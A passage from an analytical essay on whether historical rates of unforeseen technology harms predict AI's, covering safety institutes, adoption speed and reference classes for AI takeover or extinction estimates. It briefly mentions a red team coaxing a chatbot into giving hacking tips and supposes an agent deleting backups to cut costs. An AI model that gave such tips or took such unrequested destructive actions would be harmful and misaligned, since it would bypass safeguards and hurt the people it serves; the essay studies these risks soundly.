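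Governments are also looking for harms from AI. Stanford HAI lists AI safety institutes operating in Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel, and others recently launched or in preparation elsewhere. Britain's AI Security Institute alone has more than 100 technical staff. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that MIT researchers had mapped over 1,000 laws, policies and similar documents by April 2026 to see which risks they cover.

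Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe what the company will do if a model has them. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks". Its rules for high-risk uses, which have not yet taken effect, will require companies to identify risks only if they are known or "reasonably foreseeable".

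All this is far more than anyone did for coal or CFCs. The contrast with nuclear power and medicines is weaker, because their developers also paid people to look for harms.

### AI systems that look for harms

AI might also help people search for possible harms. An analyst could give a language model a description of a product, its users and the systems connected to it, then ask how the product might cause damage. A second model could remove duplicates and implausible ideas, and people could investigate the rest. Developers already use language models to write hostile test questions for other models.

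The main advantage would be the number of cases a computer could examine. MIT's database sorts AI risks into 24 subdomains, which form 276 possible pairs. Checking how each pair might combine in 20 industries would mean examining 5,520 cases, which is too many for most committees.

Automation already helps people find harms that have occurred. The OECD uses software to collect incidents from news reports in many languages, and Stanford HAI reports that this software found 435 in January 2026. That is more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025, although its editors check each case and the two groups use different criteria.

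It is less clear whether language models can find harms nobody has described. They learn from published text, so they may mostly repeat dangers that people have already identified, and a second model used to check the first one's ideas may have the same gaps. A fair test would be to train a model only on texts written before a harm became known, then see whether it predicts that harm. The test would also have to limit the number of predictions, since a model that makes enough of them will mention almost anything.

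### Changing software after release

A company can monitor an AI system after release and change it, whereas nobody could recall CFCs that had escaped into the air. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a team at the AI Security Institute that simulates attacks on AI systems. The team recently took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips. It shares its findings with the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back.

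This ability does not lower the miss rate, but it could reduce the damage from a missed harm. If *d* is the fraction by which later corrections cut unlisted harms, the earlier formula becomes

unlisted share = m(1 − d) / (m(1 − d) + (1 − m)(1 − c))

If corrections halve the unlisted harms in the earlier example, the unlisted share falls from 73 per cent to 57 per cent. If they cut those harms by 75 per cent, the share falls to 40 per cent.

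But somebody has to notice the harm first. The University of Technology Sydney connects Pichai's remarks with the "Collingridge dilemma". The philosopher David Collingridge observed in 1980 that a technology's bad effects often emerge only once it is in use everywhere. By then people may depend on it. Critch and Russell similarly say that AI may be hard to give up even if it begins to harm us. And when a developer lets anyone download a model, it can't change the copies that other people hold.

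### Concentrated attention

A large field can still miss the main harm if most researchers study the same few dangers. The makers of CFCs considered safety, but they focused mainly on the dangers they knew from earlier refrigerants.

Critch and Russell found in 2023 that most research papers on AI's dangers to society had focused on a single advanced system with the wrong goals. They pointed out that several systems can also cause harm together when nobody in particular is responsible. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between many companies' trading programs wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage.

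The conference papers also cover safety subjects unevenly. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted between 2019 and 2026, about 73 per cent were on four subjects: understanding what happens inside a model, training it to behave as intended, making it withstand hostile inputs, and testing it with simulated attacks. Only 45 were mainly about interactions between AI systems, and three about biological risks. These figures somewhat overstate the unevenness, because a method for understanding a model could reveal many different dangers, and because papers on fairness and truthfulness were counted in separate categories.

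A defender of the argument could reply that the miss rate counts only dominant harms, so researchers are right to concentrate on the largest dangers. This reply works if researchers have guessed correctly which dangers are largest. A defender could also reply that some searches don't begin with a theory of what is dangerous. For example, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorted the 148 cases added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026. The cases included 27 of fraud and impersonation, 25 of political manipulation, 19 of errors in legal and other records, and 18 involving robots, vehicles and other physical systems.

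Even these records depend on where editors look. About 15 of the 148 cases come from Kosovo, because Atherton went back through local news there for incidents that foreign media had ignored. Atherton therefore warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harms occur. The Kosovo search is also a small piece of evidence that more searching finds more harms.

### Shared assumptions

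Adding searchers helps much less if they all think alike. Suppose that a share *b* of harms lies in a blind spot common to every team, and that each team independently has a chance *q* of missing any other harm. With *n* teams, the miss rate is

m = b + (1 − b)qⁿ

The following table uses invented figures, with *q* at 50 per cent.

| Number of teams | Miss rate with no shared blind spot | Miss rate if 20% of harms are in a shared blind spot |
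|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20.1% |

Ten teams find nearly everything unless they share a blind spot, in which case the miss rate stays at or above 20 per cent however many teams join.

Overlapping funders and employers are reasons to suspect that AI researchers share some assumptions. Coefficient Giving provided about 72 per cent of the funding that Manifund lists for 2025. Several leaders of the AI Security Institute previously worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, both large AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the backers of the institute's main research fund, the Alignment Project, which the institute said had reached £27 million by February 2026.

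However, the lists of AI risks differ a good deal. When the database was first released, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough list left out about 30 per cent of the risks found across all of them. Newcomers are also joining the field. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a known link to an established safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 checked for 2026. It is therefore unlikely that everyone in the field thinks exactly alike, but comparing the lists can't reveal a harm that is missing from all of them.

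Critch and Russell tried to avoid blind spots by using logic. They built a decision tree with questions such as whether a single group is responsible for the AI system and whether the system's creators expected or intended harm. The answers sort every possible harm to society into one of six types. One type, AI that turns out "worse than expected", would cover almost any harm the creators had failed to foresee.

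The tree therefore covers every case the way a risk table with a row for "other" does, and its categories are just as hard to act on. Critch and Russell acknowledge that a complete classification is not necessarily useful, and they add stories showing how each type of harm might happen. In one, companies automate their management and trade increasingly with one another until they use up land, water and oxygen that people need.

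### Searchers without authority

Many of the people who look for AI's harms have no power over the products. The AI Security Institute, for example, passes its findings to companies, which make the changes. But others are closer to those in power. The institute's chief technology officer also advises the British prime minister on AI, and the EU's AI Office can enforce the AI Act as well as evaluate models.

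Defenders of the argument can answer that a harm on a published list counts as foreseen, even if everyone in authority ignores it. The objection therefore concerns how much damage AI will do rather than whether anyone foresaw it.

That reply is correct but incomplete, because outsiders who lack authority may also find it harder to search for harms. They depend partly on what companies tell them, and Stanford HAI reports that the average score on an index of developers' openness fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed especially little about their training data, their computing resources and the effects of their models after release, which may be the first sign of an unlisted harm.

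### Whether the past rate is an upper bound

More searching helps only with harms that people have the knowledge to find. Nobody in Watt's time could have predicted global warming. In 1930 chemists were only beginning to understand how ozone forms and breaks down, so a larger safety staff might not have discovered what CFCs would do. If people missed most past harms because they lacked knowledge, rather than searchers, today's much larger effort may lower the miss rate for AI only slightly.

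A small improvement in the search for harms would still leave the past miss rate as an upper bound for AI, provided that AI's harms are no harder to find than those of earlier technologies. Suppose they are harder to find, and the same effort that missed four in ten dominant harms in the past would miss six in ten with AI. Extra searching would have to find two of those six to bring the miss rate down to its past level.

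## The case that history understates it: open-ended use and fast adoption

People who think analysts will miss a larger share of AI's harms than they did with past technologies usually give two reasons. Analysts predict how a product might fail from its intended use, and a general-purpose AI model has no particular intended use, which makes its harms easier to miss. AI is also spreading quickly, which leaves little time to notice harms missing from the early lists. This second reason mainly concerns how much damage each missed harm does.

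### Deriving failures from a function

An engineer assessing a cooling pump starts with its job, which is to move a certain amount of water at a certain pressure. The pump can fail by moving too little water, too much or none, or by leaking. The engineer fills in most of the risk table by going through every part of the plant this way. The same reasoning works for a car, since a heavy machine that carries people along public roads at speed can obviously hit something.

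A general-purpose model offers no such starting point. People use the same chatbot to draft letters, write software, ask about symptoms and keep themselves company. The developer can list intended uses, but users invent others. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024), a law review article, gives the example of drug-discovery software, which can also design chemical weapons. When researchers tried this, their program designed the nerve agent VX and many other known chemical weapons in under six hours.

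Abilities can also change from one model to the next. Kolt points out that AI systems learned to translate languages and answer bar exam questions largely because developers built bigger models and used more data, and that such abilities can appear without warning. A list of harms written for one model may not apply to the next.

AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, add a further difficulty because they choose their own methods. Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce its data-storage bill. The agent might find a cheaper supplier, compress old files or delete the backups. The company knew the task, but any harm would depend on the method, which the agent chose.

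Even when a technology has a fixed function, a list of harms derived from its use can be incomplete. An engineer who predicted the failures of CFCs from their use in refrigerators would have listed leaks, poisoning and fire, but not damage to the ozone layer. Thalidomide's harms were also a surprise, though the drug had a narrow purpose. These famous cases don't show whether harms are missed more or less often with narrow technologies than with open-ended ones, but they suggest that this method can miss side effects of any product.

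Open-endedness raises the miss rate if analysts find it harder to foresee harms from unplanned uses than from planned ones, and if AI has more of the former. Let *u* be the share of dominant harms that come from unplanned uses, *m₁* the miss rate for harms from planned uses, and *m₂* the miss rate for harms from unplanned uses. Then

m = (1 − u)m₁ + u·m₂

Suppose analysts miss 30 per cent of the dominant harms that come from planned uses and 70 per cent of those that come from unplanned uses. If a quarter of past dominant harms came from unplanned uses, analysts missed 40 per cent overall. If three-quarters of AI's dominant harms come from unplanned uses, they will miss 60 per cent, even if they are as good at foreseeing each kind of harm as before. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

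### Harms nobody has imagined

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument by comparing AI with medicine. A regulator assessing a new drug may worry that it damages the liver. Doctors already know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and what happens to the patient afterwards. They don't know how often this drug causes it at a given dose, and a trial can help them find out.

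With AI, analysts can't list the possible injuries or estimate how often they would occur. Carpenter and colleagues distinguish this from the uncertainty the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, in which people can name the possible events but can't give them probabilities. Toby Shevlane and others wrote in a 2023 paper that it is difficult to anticipate all the plausible routes to extreme harm from AI. Carpenter and colleagues quote this and think "impossible" would be more accurate than "difficult".

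Their comparison is less helpful for estimating a miss rate than it appears, because past miss rates describe technologies when they were new. AI may well be harder to assess than medicine is now but no harder than medicine was in the past. As they note, medicine took more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that let doctors count side effects. In the 1950s, companies did not routinely test new drugs for harm to unborn children, so thalidomide's effects came as a surprise.

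Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that "God alone knows". In their model, events can move from the last group to the others but never back, because they assume that people record whatever they imagine and never forget it. This assumption excludes warnings that are written in a memo but never reach a wider audience.

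An analyst who relies only on past events will also fall into what the essayist Nassim Taleb called the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to treat the worst disaster on record as the worst that can occur. The Roman poet Lucretius observed that a river seems enormous to someone who has never seen a larger one. Even if people miss AI's harms no more often than they missed those of past technologies, a missed harm could be larger than any those technologies caused.

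#### Writing scenarios and pricing them

Carpenter and colleagues propose an exercise to move events out of the unimagined group, based on American terrorism insurance. A government programme sends insurers a detailed story about an attack that has never happened and asks what it would cost them. In one story, a car bomb in central Atlanta scatters radioactive caesium over part of the city. The story gives the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, so each insurer can work out which of its customers would be affected.

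For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed story, such as one in which a terrorist uses a model to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Insurance underwriters would estimate how likely the event is in a given period and how much damage it would do. The agency would combine the underwriters' estimates with estimates for events that have already occurred, publish the result, and start again with a new story. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently.

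They also calculate what an analyst loses by skipping the exercise. If an imagined catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, its expected cost is λξ a year. An analyst who doesn't take part may still think of the event, with probability π. On average, that analyst's estimate is wrong by

(π − 1)λξ

Suppose the event happens once a century and costs €20 billion, so its expected cost is €200 million a year. An analyst with a one in four chance of thinking of it will underestimate that cost by €150 million on average. The exercise is most useful in its early rounds, when other analysts have had little time to think of the same events themselves.

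However, the formula compares two human estimates, and neither includes events that nobody has imagined. Each new story removes one event from that group, but the agency never learns how many remain or whether its stories include the dominant harm. For this reason, Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have done the exercise may become too confident. Underwriters might also exaggerate the probability of a frightening story, and they have no actual event to check their estimates against.

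So the proposal is a way to lower the miss rate rather than evidence that the rate is high. People on the other side of the argument cite organised efforts to anticipate harms, and this proposal is another such effort.

#### Algorithmic black swans

Kolt uses the term "algorithmic black swans" for rare, severe harms to society from the widespread use of unsafe AI. His examples include automated systems that manipulate public information, distort people's values and destabilise political institutions.

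These are serious dangers, but Kolt named them in 2024, and they appear on other published lists too. If one of them became AI's dominant harm, it would count as foreseen, at least if the entry was specific enough to act on. Kolt largely complains that policymakers neglect large-scale harms, spending too little on them compared with well-documented ones such as biased lending software.

Kolt points out that AI companies don't pay for harms spread thinly across society, so they have little financial reason to look for them. This does bear on the miss rate, because if the dominant harm is of that kind, companies may miss it despite the large sums they spend on safety. Kolt's recommendations to regulators begin with anticipation, and also include diversification and experimentation.

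### Whether the past rate already includes open-endedness

Earlier technologies were open-ended too. Steam engines pumped water out of mines before they drove mills, ships and trains. The first customers for electricity wanted it mainly for lighting and could hardly have listed its later uses. Computers run whatever programs people write for them. A miss rate taken from technologies like these already reflects the difficulty of foreseeing harms from unplanned uses, so raising it for AI because AI is open-ended would count that difficulty twice.

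The formula shows the size of the error. If the reference class consists of general-purpose technologies, and three-quarters of their dominant harms also came from unplanned uses, then the past rate was already 60 per cent and there is no need to raise it for AI. If the class is mostly drugs and chemicals, raising the rate from 40 to 60 per cent may be justified.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who argue that AI will behave much like earlier general-purpose technologies, accept that its effects on society are unpredictable. In a guide to their views, *AI as Normal Technology*, they write that the same was true of cars and social media, because social effects come from complicated interactions between people and machines. They think AI's technical progress is easier to foresee. In 2021, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published predictions that proved strikingly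 accurate about the technology but, by his own admission, much less accurate about its social effects.

In *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) find, as Collingridge did, that a technology's harmful side effects are often hard to predict until it is widely used. Their main example is social networking, and they add that it is too early to know whether AI will be an exception.

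The historical record contains fewer clear examples of harm from unplanned uses than this reply suggests. Coal's contribution to global warming depends on how much coal people burn, whatever they burn it for. So a complete list of the steam engine's future uses would not have helped Watt's contemporaries foresee global warming. Social media is a better example, but its main harm is still unclear.

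People can also put a chatbot to a new use just by typing a request, whereas a new use of electricity usually required somebody to design an appliance first. The designer of a washing machine or an electric blanket could ask how it might hurt its owner. Companies still build specialised products on AI models, and their engineers can list the ways each one might fail, but many new uses of AI never go through a design stage.

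Agents may be a larger departure, since no earlier general-purpose technology chose its own methods. The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning on related grounds. It argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that would not show that AI is continuous with past technologies.

An analyst who starts from general-purpose technologies should therefore make little or no allowance for new uses in general. A separate allowance for agents is easier to defend, but we can't use the past to measure how large it should be.

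### How fast people are adopting AI

ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in 2023. In September 2026 OpenAI put the number at 1.2 billion, or about one in seven people in the world. Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. The share of American firms that told the US Census Bureau they used AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to about 22 per cent in July 2026. If it kept rising at that pace, half would be using AI by early 2031.

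Comparing AI's adoption fairly with that of earlier technologies requires asking the same survey questions and measuring from the same kind of starting date. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, came close to this with surveys of Americans aged 18 to 64. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that they copied the wording and question order of the US government's Current Population Survey, which had asked about personal computers in 1984 and the internet in 2001, and substituted generative AI. They measured each technology's spread from the launch of its first mass-market product.

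By late 2024 nearly 40 per cent of those surveyed used generative AI. Overall, people had adopted it faster than the personal computer or the internet, but at work they had adopted it only as fast as the personal computer. Cost may explain part of the difference. In the 1980s a household had to buy an expensive machine before it could use a computer, whereas most people who tried a chatbot in 2024 already owned a phone or laptop that could run one.

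The choice of starting date also favours AI somewhat, because a technology may spend decades in laboratories before its first mass-market product, and the comparison omits those years. But the launch of that product is a sensible place to start if the aim is to measure how quickly the public is exposed to a new danger.

### Light use and deep adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the claim that AI is spreading at an unprecedented rate. They distinguish deployment (making a technology available) from diffusion (people changing how they live and work to use it). In the *AI as Normal Technology* guide, they report that almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day.

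Surveys can hide the same difference. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors reported using AI, but that included software that types up their dictated notes. In 2024, about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. Bick, Blandin and Deming's figures also fall sharply when use is defined more strictly. Among employed people, 23 per cent had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but 9 per cent used it every working day.

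The guide also criticises a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, far faster than Facebook, Instagram or Netflix. Social networks are of little use until other people have joined, and Netflix charged a subscription, so they were bound to start more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ChatGPT took another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. That slowdown did not last, and OpenAI's latest figure is six times as high.

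Their stronger evidence is historical. According to an article published by the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam raised productivity in Britain only after 1830, about sixty years after Watt patented his improved engine. Before then, steam-powered industries were too small a part of the economy, and employers had to move workers into factories. Electricity later required employers to rearrange production lines. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will likewise take decades.

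The two sides partly measure different things, and which measure matters depends on the harm. If regular conversations with a chatbot damage some people's mental health, the number of users matters, and it is already large at 1.2 billion. If the danger comes from hospitals or banks that can no longer function without AI, how deeply they have adopted it matters, and there may be years to prepare.

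Crime doesn't depend on deep adoption, because an attacker can use a new ability as soon as it is available, without retraining staff or waiting for regulators. In a May 2026 post in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan clarify that their argument about slow diffusion concerns AI's effects on jobs and the economy. They expect the damage from attacks to depend on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given ability, and they want governments to invest in society's capacity to withstand them.

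### What speed changes

Fast adoption doesn't make a harm harder to list when a technology is introduced. The people writing the first lists know the same things whether the product later attracts a million users or a billion. The miss rate depends on those lists, so adoption speed alone is no reason to expect a higher rate. Fast development is different, because a company that releases a new model every few months gives analysts less time to study each one.

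What speed increases is the number of people exposed before anyone adds the harm to a list and does something about it. As a rough calculation,

harm before correction = users × yearly harm per user × detection lag

The detection lag here is the number of years from first use until someone has noticed and corrected the harm. Suppose a product causes each user €10 of unlisted harm per year, and the detection lag is three years. If adoption is slow and the product averages 10 million users over that period, it causes €300 million of harm. If adoption is fast and it averages 500 million users, it causes €15 billion.

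This exaggerates the difference, because more users also reveal a harm sooner. If a drug injures one patient in 100,000, doctors will probably not see the pattern among the first thousand patients, but they may see it quickly among ten million. Suppose researchers need to observe a certain amount of use, *E*, before they notice anything. With *U* users they reach that amount in *E/U* years. They then need a further period, *F*, to confirm the cause and correct it, which is the same however many users there are. So

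detection lag = E/U + F

If *h* is the yearly harm per user, the harm before correction is *h*(*E* + *UF*). Let *E* be 20 million user-years (20 million people using the product for a year, or the equivalent) and *F* be one year.

| Adoption | Average users | Detection lag | Harm before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 million | 3 years | €300 million |
| Fast, with the same lag | 500 million | 3 years | €15 billion |
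| Fast, with the harm noticed sooner | 500 million | 1.04 years | €5.2 billion |

With fast adoption, researchers notice the harm after about two weeks instead of two years. The product still does about 17 times as much damage as with slow adoption, nearly all of it during the year they spend confirming and correcting the problem. If they could correct it as soon as they noticed it, the harm would be €200 million at either speed.

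The harm from fast adoption therefore depends heavily on *F*. A company may be able to fix a simple fault within days in a model it runs on its own computers. It can't do the same for copies others have downloaded, and a problem in how people relate to chatbots may have no quick technical fix.

### Harms that more users do not reveal quickly

Some harms take years to appear in anyone. If a product caused an illness that appeared only after ten years, *F* would be at least ten, and having a billion users instead of a million would not reveal the illness any sooner. In the example above, raising *F* from one year to ten increases the damage under fast adoption from €5.2 billion to €50.2 billion. Possible AI examples include students who never learn to write well because a chatbot writes for them, and professionals who gradually lose skills they no longer practise.

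Other harms occur only when a technology has many users. Carpenter and colleagues begin their paper with the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl's remark that a good story should predict the traffic jam rather than the car. Nobody could have discovered traffic jams by watching the first hundred drivers. Similarly, one bank that uses an AI model to decide when to sell shares may do no damage, but a thousand banks using the same model might all sell at once. Harms like these don't occur while use is light, so a safe early period isn't evidence that wide use will be safe.

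Fast adoption can also leave researchers without a good comparison group. Epidemiologists linked smoking to lung cancer partly by comparing smokers with non-smokers. If almost every teenager starts using chatbots within a few years and teenage anxiety then rises, researchers will find few non-users to compare with users, and those few may differ in other ways. Researchers get a better natural experiment when a technology spreads slowly from one region to another.

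Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people who got the internet at home in the 1990s had often tried it first at work or at a friend's house. They learned to use it safely while it was still limited by slow connections and a small number of websites. AI companies now release new abilities to everyone at once, and users have to decide immediately whether to rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion only slightly faster. Even so, it has shortened the period in which mistakes were small, and some effects of chatbots on their users' mental health have already surprised most observers.

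### Speed and the unlisted share

The formula for the unlisted share can include these effects. In the earlier example, corrections cut unlisted harms by half and the unlisted share was 57 per cent. If fast adoption delays corrections so that they cut unlisted harms by only a quarter, the share rises to 67 per cent, with no change in the miss rate.

But fast adoption also leaves less time to take precautions against foreseen harms. If those precautions cut foreseen harms by 50 per cent instead of 75, the unlisted share falls to 50 per cent, which is lower than before adoption sped up. Total damage is still about 70 per cent higher than before, because both kinds of harm have grown.

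## The case that no past rate carries over

The two previous arguments were for adjusting a past miss rate down or up for AI. A third group of critics objects to starting from a past rate. Some think AI differs too much from every earlier technology for any past rate to apply, and others think prediction matters less than the power to prevent harm. Most critics who think AI is too different have written about the probability that it will cause human extinction, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to missed harms.

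### Several classes for one technology

Any single case belongs to many groups with different rates, so the estimate depends on which group is chosen. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that comparing a driver with a different group might change the estimated risk of an accident by 20 per cent, a difference an insurance company can tolerate. Insurers also make many predictions, and Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem across many predictions but can't solve it for an individual case, and AI is an individual case.

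An analyst could put AI in at least four classes.

| Class | Reason to include AI | What the class suggests about the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Many industries use it for many purposes | Anything from none to two out of three, depending on the coding rule |
| Hazardous technologies | It could do severe damage | Low if the class is mostly nuclear, high if it is mostly chemicals such as CFCs |
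| Software | It is software | Unknown, because nobody has counted |
| New intelligent agents | It may come to act independently and outthink people | None, because the animals that humans displaced published no risk lists |

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, thinks AI belongs in three groups at once. It resembles nuclear technology because it could do irreversible damage, and the Industrial Revolution because it changes work throughout the economy. It also continues fifty years of progress in computing, after the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. From the nuclear comparison he suggests independent audits and export controls, and from the industrial one, retraining and wage insurance. The computing comparison gives him reason to expect a few dominant producers and less privacy.

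These comparisons were made for purposes other than measuring foresight. Makrehchi, for example, compares AI with nuclear technology because of the damage both could do. But the main harm of a nuclear bomb was easy to list, since causing it is the bomb's purpose. Another technology could be just as destructive but have harms that are much harder to predict. Whether a miss rate carries over depends on how similar the two cases are in what people could know when they listed the harms.

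Makrehchi also proposes five tests of whether AI still fits the pattern of earlier technologies. Three of them check whether simple trends still predict AI's performance, whether AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, and whether audits and incident reports still reduce harm. The results could give an analyst reason to drop a reference class, but they wouldn't supply a miss rate for the classes that remain.

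### Freitas-Groff's range

The choice of reference class can greatly change an estimate. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff estimated the probability that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than people across a wide range of tasks, will cause human extinction by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined his reference classes.

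This is not a miss rate, because extinction is on many published lists of AI's dangers and would count as foreseen if AI caused it. The exercise is useful here because the answers differ so widely. The table gives his figures for a fifty-year period.

| Class | What he counted | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New intelligent species | Species that die out after a more capable one arrives | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
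| Past inventions | Threatening inventions, none of which has caused human extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Product defects | Recalled cars and meat, withdrawn drugs | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI so far | Serious incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The averages alone differ by a factor of more than 1,200. The estimates also vary within a class, because the same evidence about extinct animals gives different figures depending on which species count as intelligent. About half of the world's large animal species died out shortly after humans reached them, which suggests a figure of 50 per cent. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have not caused any extinctions. Averaging over all eight gives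 6.25 per cent, and averaging over about 450 species of primate gives 0.11 per cent.

The figures for past inventions have a similar weakness. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the record contains no extinctions to count. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard statistical assumption, under which *n* harmless inventions imply a probability of about

0.5 / (n + 1)

that the next one will cause extinction. With seven harmless cases the formula gives about 6 per cent, and with eighty it gives 0.6 per cent. These are close to the two ends of his range, which covers inventions counted singly and inventions grouped into categories.

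He calls the exercise rough and says he chose the weights by judgement, giving most weight to the comparison with intelligent species. He also answers the common complaint that such arguments turn into "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing a class that suits it. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. That is a fair defence, but knowing why people disagree doesn't bring their estimates closer together.

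Miss rates should vary less from one reference class to another than extinction probabilities do. Extinction probabilities can be tiny, so one can easily be a thousand times another. A miss rate is unlikely to be tiny, because dominant harms have gone unlisted several times in the past century. If one class gave a miss rate of 10 per cent and another gave 70, the second would be only seven times the first, though that difference would still be large enough to change many decisions.

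### Views of history behind the choice

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that experts' disagreement about whether AGI will transform society is mostly about history and philosophy, not computing. An expert can know how a model works without knowing how far back to look for a trend or whether the trend will continue.

Both those who expected endless growth and those who expected it to level off have extrapolated badly. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, working from the growth of coal production, predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, a critic of such predictions, prefers S-shaped curves, which level off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected use to stop rising at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has since reached about 92 per cent.

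Choosing a reference class for AI requires a similar judgement about history. An analyst who groups AI with electricity assumes that people will adopt and regulate it as they did earlier tools, while one who groups it with new intelligent species assumes that it may not remain a tool. Fisher and Severini think technical experts have no special authority on such questions, and they want historians, philosophers and political theorists to take part.

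Their criticism, however, concerns forecasts of technical progress over decades. A historian can calculate a past miss rate without such a forecast, by comparing what the lists included with the harm that followed. The argument makes it harder to choose a class for AI, but it doesn't cast doubt on the rate within each class.

### Whether a miss is as unusual as extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor claim there is no reference class for human extinction caused by AI. They accept that this is a matter of degree, because choosing a class always takes some judgement. In their view, a class is useful to the extent that the causes of the past events resemble what would cause the new one. They think extinct animals and industrial accidents fail this test, because we can't learn from either whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

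Miss rates, which measure how often people left a technology's worst danger off their lists, hold up better under the same test. Those people had limited knowledge and money, and often a company was waiting to sell the product. The people who list AI's harms work under similar conditions, even if the technology is new. Where their situation differs, for instance because there are more of them or because AI has more uses, that is a reason to adjust the past rate rather than discard it.

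Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's track record can't show whether he exaggerates very rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the other forecaster was better. This is a serious problem for predictions of extinction, but a much smaller one for miss rates. In a sample of twenty technologies with one dominant harm each, a miss rate of 40 per cent would produce about eight misses, and 10 per cent about two.

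The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that even extinction has partial precedents. He divides extinction by AI into three steps: people build AI more capable than themselves, its goals conflict with theirs, and the less capable species dies out. Chess programs, misbehaving chatbots and invasive animals each provide some evidence about one step, so an analyst can estimate a probability for each step and multiply the three. Tokson concludes that history is an imperfect guide but estimation is "hardly futile".

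An event can be new as a whole and familiar in its parts. But each part needs its own reference class, and multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If three estimates are each ten times too high, their product is a thousand times too high. An analyst who estimates separate miss rates for planned and unplanned uses of AI needs suitable past cases for each.

If we can learn nothing about AI from the past, that weakens optimistic arguments as much as pessimistic ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Similarly, a person who rejects every past miss rate can't use earlier technologies as evidence that today's lists are good enough.

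### Whether the miss rate is the wrong quantity

The other version of this view is less concerned with prediction. In *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) say that computer scientists tend to equate anticipating harm with predicting it. They define anticipation as building the capacity to reduce harm, and divide it into four steps: planning, foresight, action and governance, and evaluation.

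Their example is a chatbot that the US Department of Veterans Affairs might offer to veterans waiting to see a counsellor. During foresight, the team might realise that officials could use the chatbot's popularity to justify cutting appointments with real counsellors. The department could then commit in advance to keeping those appointments. It would also have to decide what to do if a veteran seems to be in danger, such as whether to call the police or provide support that veterans have helped to define.

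Katzman and colleagues would judge such a team by how it worked and what it did, rather than by the accuracy of its predictions. If a team foresees a harm and prevents it, the prediction doesn't come true, but the team has succeeded. Katzman and colleagues want developers to be legally liable if they skip a step or do it badly and harm follows. They also want unions and community groups to have the power to challenge companies, and employees to be protected when they report risks.

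Their argument suggests an objection to relying on a miss rate, though they don't discuss miss rates. If the damage a technology does depends mainly on who has the power and money to prevent it, longer lists of predicted harms may achieve little. Governments and companies have ignored many warnings, which supports this.

The objection is much less convincing for a harm that nobody has listed. In 1930, a strict regulator with the power to ban any refrigerant would probably have approved CFCs, because they lacked the known dangers of earlier refrigerants and nobody yet knew that they could damage the ozone layer.

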